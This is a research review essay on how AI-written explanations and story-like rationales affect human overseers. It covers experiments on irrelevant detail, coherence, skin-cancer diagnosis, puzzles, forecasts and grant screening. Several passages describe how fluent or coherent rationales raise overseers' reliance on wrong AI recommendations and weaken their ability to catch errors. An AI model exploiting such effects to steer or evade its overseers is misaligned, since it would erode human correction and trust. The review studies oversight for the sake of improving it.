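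### A clue that should change nothing

Besides causes, stories contain details that are true but irrelevant to the conclusion. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) tested how such details affect people's beliefs. In a laboratory at the University of Siena, 379 participants had to work out which of two people had committed a series of thefts. They received ten clues, one at a time, and after each clue they gave the probability that a particular suspect was guilty. They earned more money for more accurate answers.

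The experimenters explained that each clue had a 45% chance of naming the thief, a 30% chance of naming the innocent suspect and a 25% chance of naming neither. Clues that named neither gave details such as the mayor offering a reward or security cameras breaking down.

Bayes' rule gives the correct response to each clue:

new odds = old odds × P(clue if Suspect 1 is guilty) / P(clue if Suspect 2 is guilty)

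Suppose a participant starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

- A clue names Suspect 1. The odds become 1 × 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, so the probability that Suspect 1 is guilty rises to 60%.
- Another clue names Suspect 1. The odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%.
- The mayor offers a reward. This clue is equally likely whoever is guilty, so the odds become 2.25 × 0.25/0.25 = 2.25. The probability stays at 69%.

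Many participants changed their answer anyway, often to exactly 50%. Doing that here would discard the evidence from the first two clues. If a third clue then named Suspect 1, the participant would go up to 60% instead of 77%.

Some participants faced the same problem with coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, where a white ball was uninformative. Others read the theft story with each uninformative clue replaced by a message saying there was no new information.

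| After an uninformative signal | Story with empty clues | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often participants changed their answer | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of change, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants whose answers best fit a rule of resetting to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

The rule in the last row is to roughly follow Bayes' rule after informative clues and return to 50% after uninformative ones.

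The two versions of the theft story provide the clearest contrast. They had the same plot and suspects, so the difference in results came from the empty details rather than the story setting alone. There is weaker evidence that empty details do more harm in a story than white balls do in an urn. Participants in the story condition changed their answers more, and more of them fit the resetting rule. But when Albertazzi and colleagues compared how often people reset after the same weight of evidence, the story and urn conditions differed by only about 3 to 10 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

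Some of the resetting may have been caution about money, since an answer of 50% guaranteed an unsure participant 75 points out of 100 whoever was guilty. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants who got "no information" messages were paid the same way and rarely reset. Participants who had reset also seemed to continue from 50% when the next informative clue arrived, as if they had lost the earlier evidence.

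The empty clues made people less sure, so the result is not evidence that stories persuade people of their conclusions. In simulations based on the results, people who read the empty clues typically needed 74 signals to become 95% sure of either suspect, compared with 42 for those who got "no information" messages. Irrelevant detail could make it harder for an overseer to become sure that the AI is wrong. If the foundation expects its officers to have strong grounds for overruling the system, their doubt would favour the AI. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not help, because every detail could be true.

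### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

Coherent accounts are usually easy to follow, and people tend to like and trust information that takes little effort to understand. *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (2021) tested whether this explains why stories persuade. Most of its 554 student participants heard a recording about caffeine overdose, while a small group heard nothing. The recording had two versions of equal length. In one, a character suffers an overdose. For the other, the researchers removed the character and plot, then numbered the paragraphs and shuffled them. They also added white noise to half of the recordings to make listening harder.

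The students found the story slightly easier to process, by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, and those who found a message easier to process also tended to find it more persuasive. But they rated the shuffled fact sheet as more persuasive overall (5.60 versus 5.38). The two formats did not differ reliably on the other four outcomes, which included how serious an overdose seemed. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Ease may have helped the story, but something else outweighed that benefit. One possible reason is that students identified more with the "students" in the fact sheet than with the story's character.

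If explanations mislead overseers because they are easy to read, story form is only one way to make them so. A short, well-spaced list could be as risky as a fluent paragraph, and a clumsy story could be fairly safe.

An easy explanation can also leave people thinking they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. In the procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain.

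The illusion was strongest for causal mechanisms. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes it as much weaker for facts and narratives and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. The narratives were film plots, and people who know a plot can usually retell it. A programme officer could likewise retell the grant story without a mistake, but may still overestimate their grasp of the mechanism behind it, such as why one departure would delay a project by fourteen months.

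Rozenblit and Keil studied what people thought they already knew, not how they judged someone else's explanation. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) list several related illusions, including people's belief that an explanation they receive is correct and complete. They add that a satisfying explanation may discourage scientists from looking deeper. Their paper is an essay that offers examples and does not include an experiment on readers.

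One of those examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s worked out which of three dice outcomes was most probable. His calculation was right, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who checked only his answer would have had no reason to doubt his explanation, and an overseer who confirms that an AI's verdict is right faces the same difficulty. Changing the problem would have exposed Newton's error, much as adding a statistician to the proposal would test the AI's rationale.

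### What each explanation predicts for oversight

The grant rationale is four sentences of plain causal prose, too dry to absorb readers. If stories cause missed errors by absorbing readers, the rationale should be harmless, but if coherence is the cause, it could still lead readers to miss errors.

| Change to the rationale | If absorption is the cause | If coherence is the cause |
|---|---|---|
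| Turn the list of facts into the short causal paragraph | No more missed errors | More missed errors |
| Keep the list, but add the causal claims in order | No more missed errors | More missed errors |
| Add a vivid scene, such as data sitting untouched on a laptop | More missed errors, if it draws the reader in | Little change, unless it fills a gap in the account |
| Add a rival account in which a late ethics approval caused the delay | Little change | Fewer missed errors |

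The two explanations also call for different remedies. A developer worried about absorption would ask the system for a drier style. Under the coherence explanation, a drier style would remove the vividness but leave the misleading causal claims. The jury experiment and the problems about Mr P. and the heart attack favour the coherence explanation, since each changed people's judgements by altering a few words or the order of the information.

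Relying on coherence is sometimes reasonable, because false accounts can be harder to make coherent. Suppose a human analyst is right 70% of the time and produces a coherent story for 90% of correct verdicts but only 60% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a coherent story multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 70% to 78%.

A language model that has to justify whatever verdict it receives may write an equally coherent story whether the verdict is right or wrong. Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 this kind of task when they asked it for a plausible story about another model's prediction. If 95% of the stories a model writes are coherent in both cases, the factor is 0.95/0.95, and the probability stays at 70%. The story's coherence is then no evidence that the verdict is right. An officer who is used to human analysts and still goes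 up to 78% will expect an average of 22 in every 100 verdicts to be wrong, when the real number is 30.

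## Online experiments that add a written explanation to an AI recommendation

If readers treat a coherent explanation as evidence that an AI's recommendation is right, adding one should lead them to accept more wrong recommendations. Online experiments can test this by showing some participants a recommendation alone and others a recommendation with an explanation. Because the researchers already know the right answers, they can count how often each group accepts a wrong recommendation.

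### What readers gain from a story

Much of the case for story-shaped explanations comes from four surveys by Martens and colleagues. In one, 68 people answered four questions about a credit-scoring model. They answered each question twice, about different loan applicants, once with a story GPT-4 wrote from SHAP values and once with a chart of those values.

| Task | Right with story | Right with chart |
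|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how changing two inputs would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the credit decision yourself (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The last row is also encouraging, because people understood the model better with stories but agreed with it no more often. However, with only 68 answers per format, the formats could easily tie even if the true difference were 15 points in either direction. Agreement rates also don't measure whether people caught the model's mistakes.

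The SHAP chart is also a weak comparison, because non-specialists find such charts hard to read. A plain sentence naming the three largest contributions might have worked as well as the story.

Two other surveys asked whether the stories were convincing. The 66 members of the general audience nearly always said yes, and 36 data scientists did so in 77.8% of cases. Neither group had to detect errors, because the text above the story stated whether the prediction was correct. Five of the data scientists complained that the stories added assumptions, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". In the paper's own loan example, the story describes an applicant who rents as living "in their own house".

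The remaining survey used photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled a missile. Each of 82 people wrote an explanation of the mistakes and then read one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 had information on which part of the picture had caused the mistake (for the lighthouse, a cloud), people found its explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. When it lacked that information and its explanation was a guess, the figure was still 66.8%. People took an average of 68 seconds to write an explanation and 5 seconds to judge GPT-4's, which leaves little time for checking.

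### The same prediction in three tones

Marusich and colleagues tested whether explanations change decisions. They recruited 320 people on Prolific and split them into eight groups of 40. Four groups predicted whether students would pass a class, and four predicted whether people earned more than $108,000 a year. For each task, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the other three groups also read either neutral, persuasive or "extreme" explanations. Each participant judged 20 cases, rated their confidence in each answer and then learned whether it was correct. GPT-4o was right about 68% of the time on students and about 74% on incomes.

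All three kinds of explanation used the same facts and could be equally one-sided. In one income case, a 28-year-old manager worked only 28 hours a week, an obvious reason to doubt a high salary. The neutral explanation was that bonuses and stock options could make up for the short hours. The persuasive one was that the manager might earn a high hourly wage, and the extreme one described the hours as "a strategic choice".

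The researchers preregistered three predictions, meaning that they put them on record before collecting data. They expected more persuasive text to lower accuracy, raise reliance and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. The results were as follows:

- **Accuracy** did not differ detectably between the four conditions (p = .44).
- **Reliance** did differ (p = .03), but in an unexpected order. Only the neutral explanations clearly raised it above the level for the prediction alone (p = .03). The persuasive ones had a smaller and less certain effect (p just under .09), and with the extreme ones reliance fell back towards the starting level.
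- **Confidence** tracked accuracy about equally well in every condition.

Reliance can rise while accuracy stays flat if people also follow more wrong advice, as the accuracy formula shows. The team ran an exploratory analysis after seeing these results, and it suggests that this happened. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, but the explanations raised the rate for wrong predictions as much as the rate for right ones, and sometimes more. If that holds up, explanations reduced discernment in some conditions, but the team reports no significance test for this.

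The finding of no change in accuracy is little reassurance, because an experiment of this size would probably miss a small change. If an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow both its correct and its incorrect recommendations five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only two points.

In exploratory analyses, participants took longest to answer after extreme explanations. They may have been arguing with the text, but much of the recorded time was probably spent reading, because timing began when the last word appeared and the words appeared at an average of about 960 a minute, far faster than most people read. Also in these analyses, 30.0% of participants who saw the prediction alone scored higher than the AI, as did 31.2% with neutral explanations, 22.5% with persuasive ones and 23.8% with extreme ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

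The neutral style raised reliance most, although the most story-like of the published samples is the extreme income text, which opens by inviting the audience into "the life of this remarkable individual". This result fits poorly with the view that story form increases reliance, but the propaganda in the extreme texts may have put readers off and hidden any effect of the storytelling.

Participants also learned the right answer after every case, so they could work out how often GPT-4o was wrong. Overseers often lack this feedback, and without it the explanations might have had a larger effect.

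### Skin photographs and the AI's mistakes

A larger experiment shows more clearly what happens when the AI is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people with no medical background to look at photographs and tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right on 10 of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others got a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V, which had not made the prediction. The table shows how the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

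| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy, in the last column, would choose the written explanations, even though they lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was highest because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would lower overall accuracy when that AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

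Most of this effect is a general increase in deference to the AI. Because there were only two possible answers, the written explanations made people follow wrong advice more often by the same 6.5 points and right advice more often by the same 4.8, so their discernment between the two fell by under 2 points. The extra harm from wrong advice is also uncertain. Using a statistical model, the team estimated it at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

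The quality of the text seemed to matter little to these readers. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, even people with poor written explanations did about 12 points better than people with poor heat maps. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news article about the published study, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

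Vague explanations are not much like stories. When the AI mistook one mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that one half's shape "does not match the other half". Asymmetry is on the standard checklist for melanoma, and the model had applied that criterion to an ambiguous picture. The explanation is fluent and misleading, but it describes no events and almost no causes.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed their top three diagnoses for 12 cases. Unaided, they put the correct condition first 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised that by 21.5 percentage points. They did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and written explanations did not make them do worse when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the influence of persuasive explanations as falling sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

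Training may explain less of the difference than this suggests. Xu, Hu and colleagues warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable. One reason is that the laypeople were right about 70% of the time on their own, so bad advice could spoil many correct answers. The physicians had few correct answers to lose, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not change their score. Both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

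Some medical training evidently does not prevent explanations from misleading people when the AI is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students for *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. The AI was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points in those cases and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result from physicians, including radiologists, in an experiment comparing several explanation formats. A step-by-step account of the model's reasoning improved diagnoses by 7.2% over the answer alone (p = .040) and by 9.7% over a differential diagnosis, which gives the conditions that could fit the case (p = .004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Such comparisons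 between two written formats are rare, and in this one the more sequential format led to better diagnoses. But the formats also differ in content, since the step-by-step account supports a single answer while the differential diagnosis gives alternatives.

### A paradox that shrank in revision

These studies may disagree partly because some explanations are easier for readers to check than others. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on visual puzzles, where a verbal explanation is hard to check, and on written arguments, where checking is easier. They reported that fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without consistently improving accuracy.

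The first experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. For each puzzle, 27 people chose the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

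Participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but adding an explanation increased only their confidence. Half of the explanations were heat maps, and the figures combine these with the written ones, so the effect can't be attributed to fluent prose alone.

In the second experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each. One group worked alone, and the others had help from an AI that was wrong on four of the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues measured "error recovery", or how often someone rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one. People who saw written explanations did this 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. This was the main evidence that explanations "mask" errors, but it has several weaknesses.

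- The puzzles had eight options, so someone could reject the AI's answer and still choose wrongly. People working alone got only 24.6% right, so some of the low recovery is just difficulty.
- The probabilities showed people the AI's second choice, which is a direct hint about where to look if the first choice is wrong.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers for the explanation group, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied those for the probability group. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each group, to get six right answers and four wrong ones from each AI.
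- Each percentage comes from 20 people facing four errors each, so the comparison is 13 recoveries out of 80 against 30 out of 80.

The first version of the paper reported a highly significant difference in error recovery, but it gave exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, so one of the two was probably a mistake. The revised version, more cautiously titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports that the difference in error recovery narrowly missed significance (p = .055). That result is compatible with a real effect but too weak to justify naming a paradox.

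People in this experiment rated the probability display higher than the written explanations for understanding, clarity and trust, so again there was no preference for fluent text. The display also led to slightly better accuracy (60.5% against 57.0%).

Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, where 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

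| What people saw | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw AI-written explanations followed more of the AI's right answers, avoided more of its wrong ones, and scored higher than the AI itself. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, whereas people solving visual puzzles have to translate the words back into shapes.

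Another possible reason is the prompt, which required ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each answer choice and give its confidence in each. If participants saw all of that text, they could read about the rival answers as well as the one the AI preferred. This would be like giving the programme officer a sentence on the late ethics approval along with the story about the statistician, which should help if coherence is what misleads readers.

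A 24-point gain between groups of 20 may not replicate. *Explaining Too Much?*, a preregistered experiment with 559 people by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, used ten similar problems and found that performance was no better with a summary of the model's reasoning than with the answer alone. Both the summary and Cohen and colleagues' explanations were fluent prose about logic, so something other than the prose seems to explain the different results, such as whether the text discusses the rival answers.

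### Explanations of the wrong forecast

Readers might also gain confidence just because some text is there. Psychologists test this with a placebo explanation, which looks like a reason but carries no useful information. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used one in a set of five experiments on forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are direct evidence only about automated reviewers. The explanations were narratives only in the loose sense, because the researchers limited them to six bullet points.

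In the placebo experiment, the models received all the figures underlying each forecast and estimated how far off the forecast was. Some also received an explanation of that forecast, while others received one for a different week's forecast.

| | No explanation | Real explanation | Wrong week's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

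Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever the text contains. The averages fit that conclusion, but the increase for the wrong week's explanation just missed significance (p = .051). In another of the five experiments, explanations did not detectably raise confidence beyond the increase already produced by the figures (p = .62).

Their last experiment has a much clearer result. The researchers corrupted the record of past electricity use, so that use looked low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks, and ran the forecasts again. The models then had to classify each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable without explanations and 15% with them. For sound forecasts, the rate was 5.0% without explanations and 1.7% with them. Discernment, the difference between the rates for corrupted and sound forecasts,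 therefore fell from 25 points to about 13.

The explanations were faithful because they correctly described how the forecasting model had used the corrupted figures. But they made those figures sound sensible and included no warning that they were unusual for the season. A grant officer could face the same problem if someone had entered the wrong project's history in the file. The story about the lost statistician would then be faithful but describe another team.

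### How far a bare answer moves people

All of these effects add to the effect of the AI's answer alone, which can be large. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that few websites describe, so that their AI model would nearly always be wrong, and told the model to answer briefly.

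In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with it answered 9.2% correctly. The people with the AI must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

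Three of the experiments paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. In the last one, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

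Financial stakes doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's advice. In the two earlier experiments with stakes, where people chose whether to consult the AI, the stakes also led them to consult it less often, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. But people with the AI still answered "I don't know" far less often than people without it. The rates in the table imply that they lost an average of 39 cents over the six questions, while people without the AI lost about 4 cents and anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

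Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Stakes made people somewhat more careful whether or not they had the AI. This is mildly encouraging for oversight because employers can reward accuracy, but ten cents is a poor guide to how people would behave with their salary or reputation at stake.

A brief AI answer was enough to cut correct responses by two-thirds, so comparing an explained answer with no AI at all can't separate the explanation's effect from the answer's. The size of the drop won't carry over to most real systems, because the AI was almost never right and participants had no file in which to check its answers. With so few right answers, it was also impossible to measure how well participants could tell them from wrong ones.

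People are harder to persuade when they have knowledge or preferences of their own to weigh against the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. They already knew how generous they wanted to be, whereas few people know the answer to a trivia question such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. An overseer with a file to read falls between these cases, because the file gives them some information to weigh against the advice.

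### Prose without a test of plot

None of the six main studies compared a story with a non-story explanation that had the same content. The table shows what each one did compare.

| Study | Text that readers saw | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Martens and colleagues | Short story | Chart of SHAP values |
| Marusich and colleagues | Paragraphs or a numbered list, in three tones | Prediction alone |
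| Xu, Hu and colleagues | Prose about visual signs | Prediction and confidence, heat map, similar images |
| Cohen and colleagues | Rationale for a puzzle or an argument | Answer alone, probabilities and other kinds of explanation |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Up to six bullet points | Figures without text, or another week's text |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Brief answer | No AI |

Only Martens and colleagues tried to produce stories, and they did not test whether readers caught errors. The other teams counted mistakes, but the explanations they studied were mostly arguments, checklists or descriptions. Their results support the claim that written explanations in general can raise reliance on wrong advice as well as right advice, especially among people who can't check the text. The results are not evidence that a list of the same reasons would be safer.

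The six studies also did not measure counterarguing, since none of the teams asked people what objections came to mind as they read. Marusich and colleagues recorded response times, and Marcoccia and colleagues counted refusals to answer, but neither measure shows what a reader was thinking. A layperson who accepted a wrong melanoma diagnosis may have thought of no objections, which would fit the psychology of stories, or may have had doubts and gone along with the AI anyway, which would be ordinary deference to a supposed expert.

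*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* distinguishes narratives from descriptions, and researchers could use that distinction to run the missing test. They could write the same causal claims in both forms, attach each version to right and wrong predictions, and ask readers to write down their objections.

The main obstacle to detecting an effect of story form is sample size. Suppose story form raised overreliance by 6.5 points, as much as written explanations did among the laypeople judging skin photographs. A simple comparison between two groups would need about 900 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Cohen and colleagues had 80 per group, Xu, Hu and colleagues about 310, and Marusich and colleagues about 450. If story form accounted for only half of the 6.5 points, each group would need about 3,700.

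## Trials with working evaluators and analysts

Few participants in the online experiments had a file to check or much training in the subject. A programme officer has both, which might be enough to weaken the effect of a persuasive rationale. Several research teams have tested people on tasks close to their ordinary work. These tasks are realistic, but the right answer is often a matter of opinion.

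### Screening health projects at MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems, with up to $1 million in funding. In the first round of screening, much as in the grant example, a person reads an application, compares it with standard criteria and decides whether it is good enough to go further. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) based the experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* on this round. In it, 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community screened 48 real applications to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge.

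Lane and colleagues had GPT-4 recommend a pass or a fail for each application and name the criteria behind each fail. Screeners saw the application alone, with GPT-4's recommendation, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked in two randomly chosen conditions and received a random selection of applications, so stricter screeners or weaker applications are unlikely to explain a difference between conditions. The screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 per person and 63 per application.

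The researchers call the version with a rationale "narrative AI", using "narrative" loosely. No group received the same reasons as a list, so comparing the two AI conditions measures the effect of adding a rationale at all, including the effect of any facts in it that the screener had overlooked.

Some of the screening criteria were objective, meaning a fact could settle them, and others were subjective and called for an opinion. For the programme officer, whether a proposal names a statistician is objective, and whether the team seems capable is subjective.

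Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application when they had AI help, with or without a rationale. Rationales made no significant difference to how often screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation when it was to pass an application or to fail it on objective grounds. When GPT-4 recommended a fail on subjective grounds, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often.

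People may rely on a rationale most where they can't check it. A screener who doubts a factual claim can look it up in the application, and what they find doesn't depend on how well GPT-4 argues. But following rationales more often on matters of opinion could also be a sensible response to better information. A bare "fail" on such a question is nearly useless to a screener, while a rationale might point out a real weakness. The 12-point rise is in reliance, and it doesn't show whether screeners made more mistakes.

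In a conference version of the paper, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) report that rationales influenced subjective judgments at all levels of expertise. However, they counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, reviewer or financial sponsor as an expert, and a sponsor may know little about health care. The finding suggests that familiarity with the organisation doesn't protect people from this influence, but it is weaker evidence about whether deep knowledge of a subject does.

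Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse activity as a rough measure of how closely they engaged with each recommendation. When GPT-4 recommended a fail on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. When it recommended a fail on subjective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree, particularly if they had only the verdict.

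A factual rationale may help a doubtful screener by giving them a specific claim to refute. If so, rationales could improve oversight of objective criteria while weakening it elsewhere. But the researchers didn't control who clicked more. Someone who already suspects a mistake will probably click more to confirm it, so the disagreement may have caused the clicking.

### One experiment, three conclusions

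The team has kept reanalysing this experiment, and its view of rationales has become more negative with each version.

| Version | Main concern | Finding about rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Whether screeners follow the AI | They follow it more often when it rejects on subjective grounds |
| 2025 | Whether their decisions improve | Better than people alone, but no better than with the verdict only |
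| 2026 | Which mistakes they make | More good applications rejected, fewer correct overrides, no gain in quality |

Even the 2024 paper, despite its hopeful title, warned that rationales could lead screeners to accept recommendations uncritically. As a remedy, it proposed that people become skilled at working with AI.

The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it rejected an application. The "paradox" is that people add explanations to strengthen human judgment, but these explanations increased reliance on the AI without improving decisions more than its verdict alone did. The researchers also saw signs that the explanations led screeners to reject unconventional applications with high potential.

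By 2026 the researchers had revised their paper to say that black-box recommendations, which come without explanations, "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Wright reports that rationales also substantially increased false negatives, applications that the screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. They also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

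These last two findings are largely the same. When GPT-4 wrongly recommends a fail, the screener either correctly overrides it or follows it and rejects a good application, so more correct overrides mean fewer good applications rejected.

The change between 2025 and 2026 may also be smaller than it sounds. If rationales produced a modest gain over people working alone, a different statistical model or way of scoring decisions could be enough to make that gain lose statistical significance. A significant improvement in one group but not in another also doesn't establish a difference between the groups. The direct comparison in the 2025 version found that rationales brought no improvement over the verdict alone, which is a weaker claim than that they did harm.

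*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the revision by the technology firm Okoone, reports that people working without GPT-4 agreed with it 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in both AI conditions. The people without AI never saw its recommendations, so 54% is how often they happened to reach the same verdict. Showing people the verdict raised agreement by about 21 points, and adding a rationale raised it little further on average. That average could easily hide the 12-point effect from the 2024 paper. If a fifth of GPT-4's recommendations were rejections on subjective grounds, a 12-point rise in agreement with those rejections would raise overall agreement by only 2.4 points.

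Okoone also reports that rationales reduced false positives, the weak applications that screeners let through. Screeners would show this mix of errors if the rationales had simply made them stricter. Suppose rationales turn 30 passes into rejections over 1,000 applications, and 15 of those 30 deserved to advance. The screeners then wrongly reject 15 more applications and wrongly pass 15 fewer, so their overall accuracy doesn't change.

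In a first round of screening, however, rejecting a good application is a worse mistake than passing a weak one, because another reviewer will see the weak one, while the good one may never get a second look. A fraud team might accept the same shift, because it would rather investigate an innocent case than miss a guilty one.

To explain why rationales make people stricter rather than more lenient, Okoone mentions negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight, and adds that a rejection commits nobody to spending anything. The task may also contribute. A case for failing an application can rest on one vivid defect, whereas a case for passing it has to cover everything that could have gone wrong and didn't, which is harder to do convincingly in a paragraph.

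Wright quotes the revision as attributing the lost overrides to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The 2025 version gives a related account that is closer to the concern about story-shaped explanations. In that version, persuasive rationales whose assessments were consistent across criteria drove much of the agreement, and the researchers suggest that screeners used coherence as a shortcut.

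This is the closest the experiment comes to testing story form, and it fits the jury research. But the researchers did not vary the coherence of GPT-4's output themselves. An application with one serious flaw is probably easy for GPT-4 to argue against consistently, and screeners might have rejected it anyway.

### Using an expert panel as the right answer

To count false negatives, the researchers need to know which applications deserved to advance. Four human experts judged this, according to Okoone. A panel is a sensible choice, since even a project's later success might depend more on luck or money than on the quality of its application. But the panel will misjudge some applications, so some of GPT-4's correct decisions will be counted as errors.

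Suppose GPT-4 is really right about 80% of applications and the panel about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 applications, the panel would mark 260 of GPT-4's recommendations as wrong:

- 180 where GPT-4 was wrong and the panel was right
- 80 where GPT-4 was right and the panel was wrong

Nearly a third of the AI's "errors" would then be correct recommendations, and a screener who followed one would be marked wrong for a good decision. Because rationales made screeners follow rejections more often, this would make the rationales look more harmful than they were. A more accurate panel would reduce the problem but not remove it.

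MIT Solve built a screening tool with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, then checked 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that people agreed with 70 of the decisions. The tool had passed eight applications that people failed, which MIT Solve considers the safer kind of mistake. It had failed two that people passed, and a second look at one of those found that the people had been wrong.

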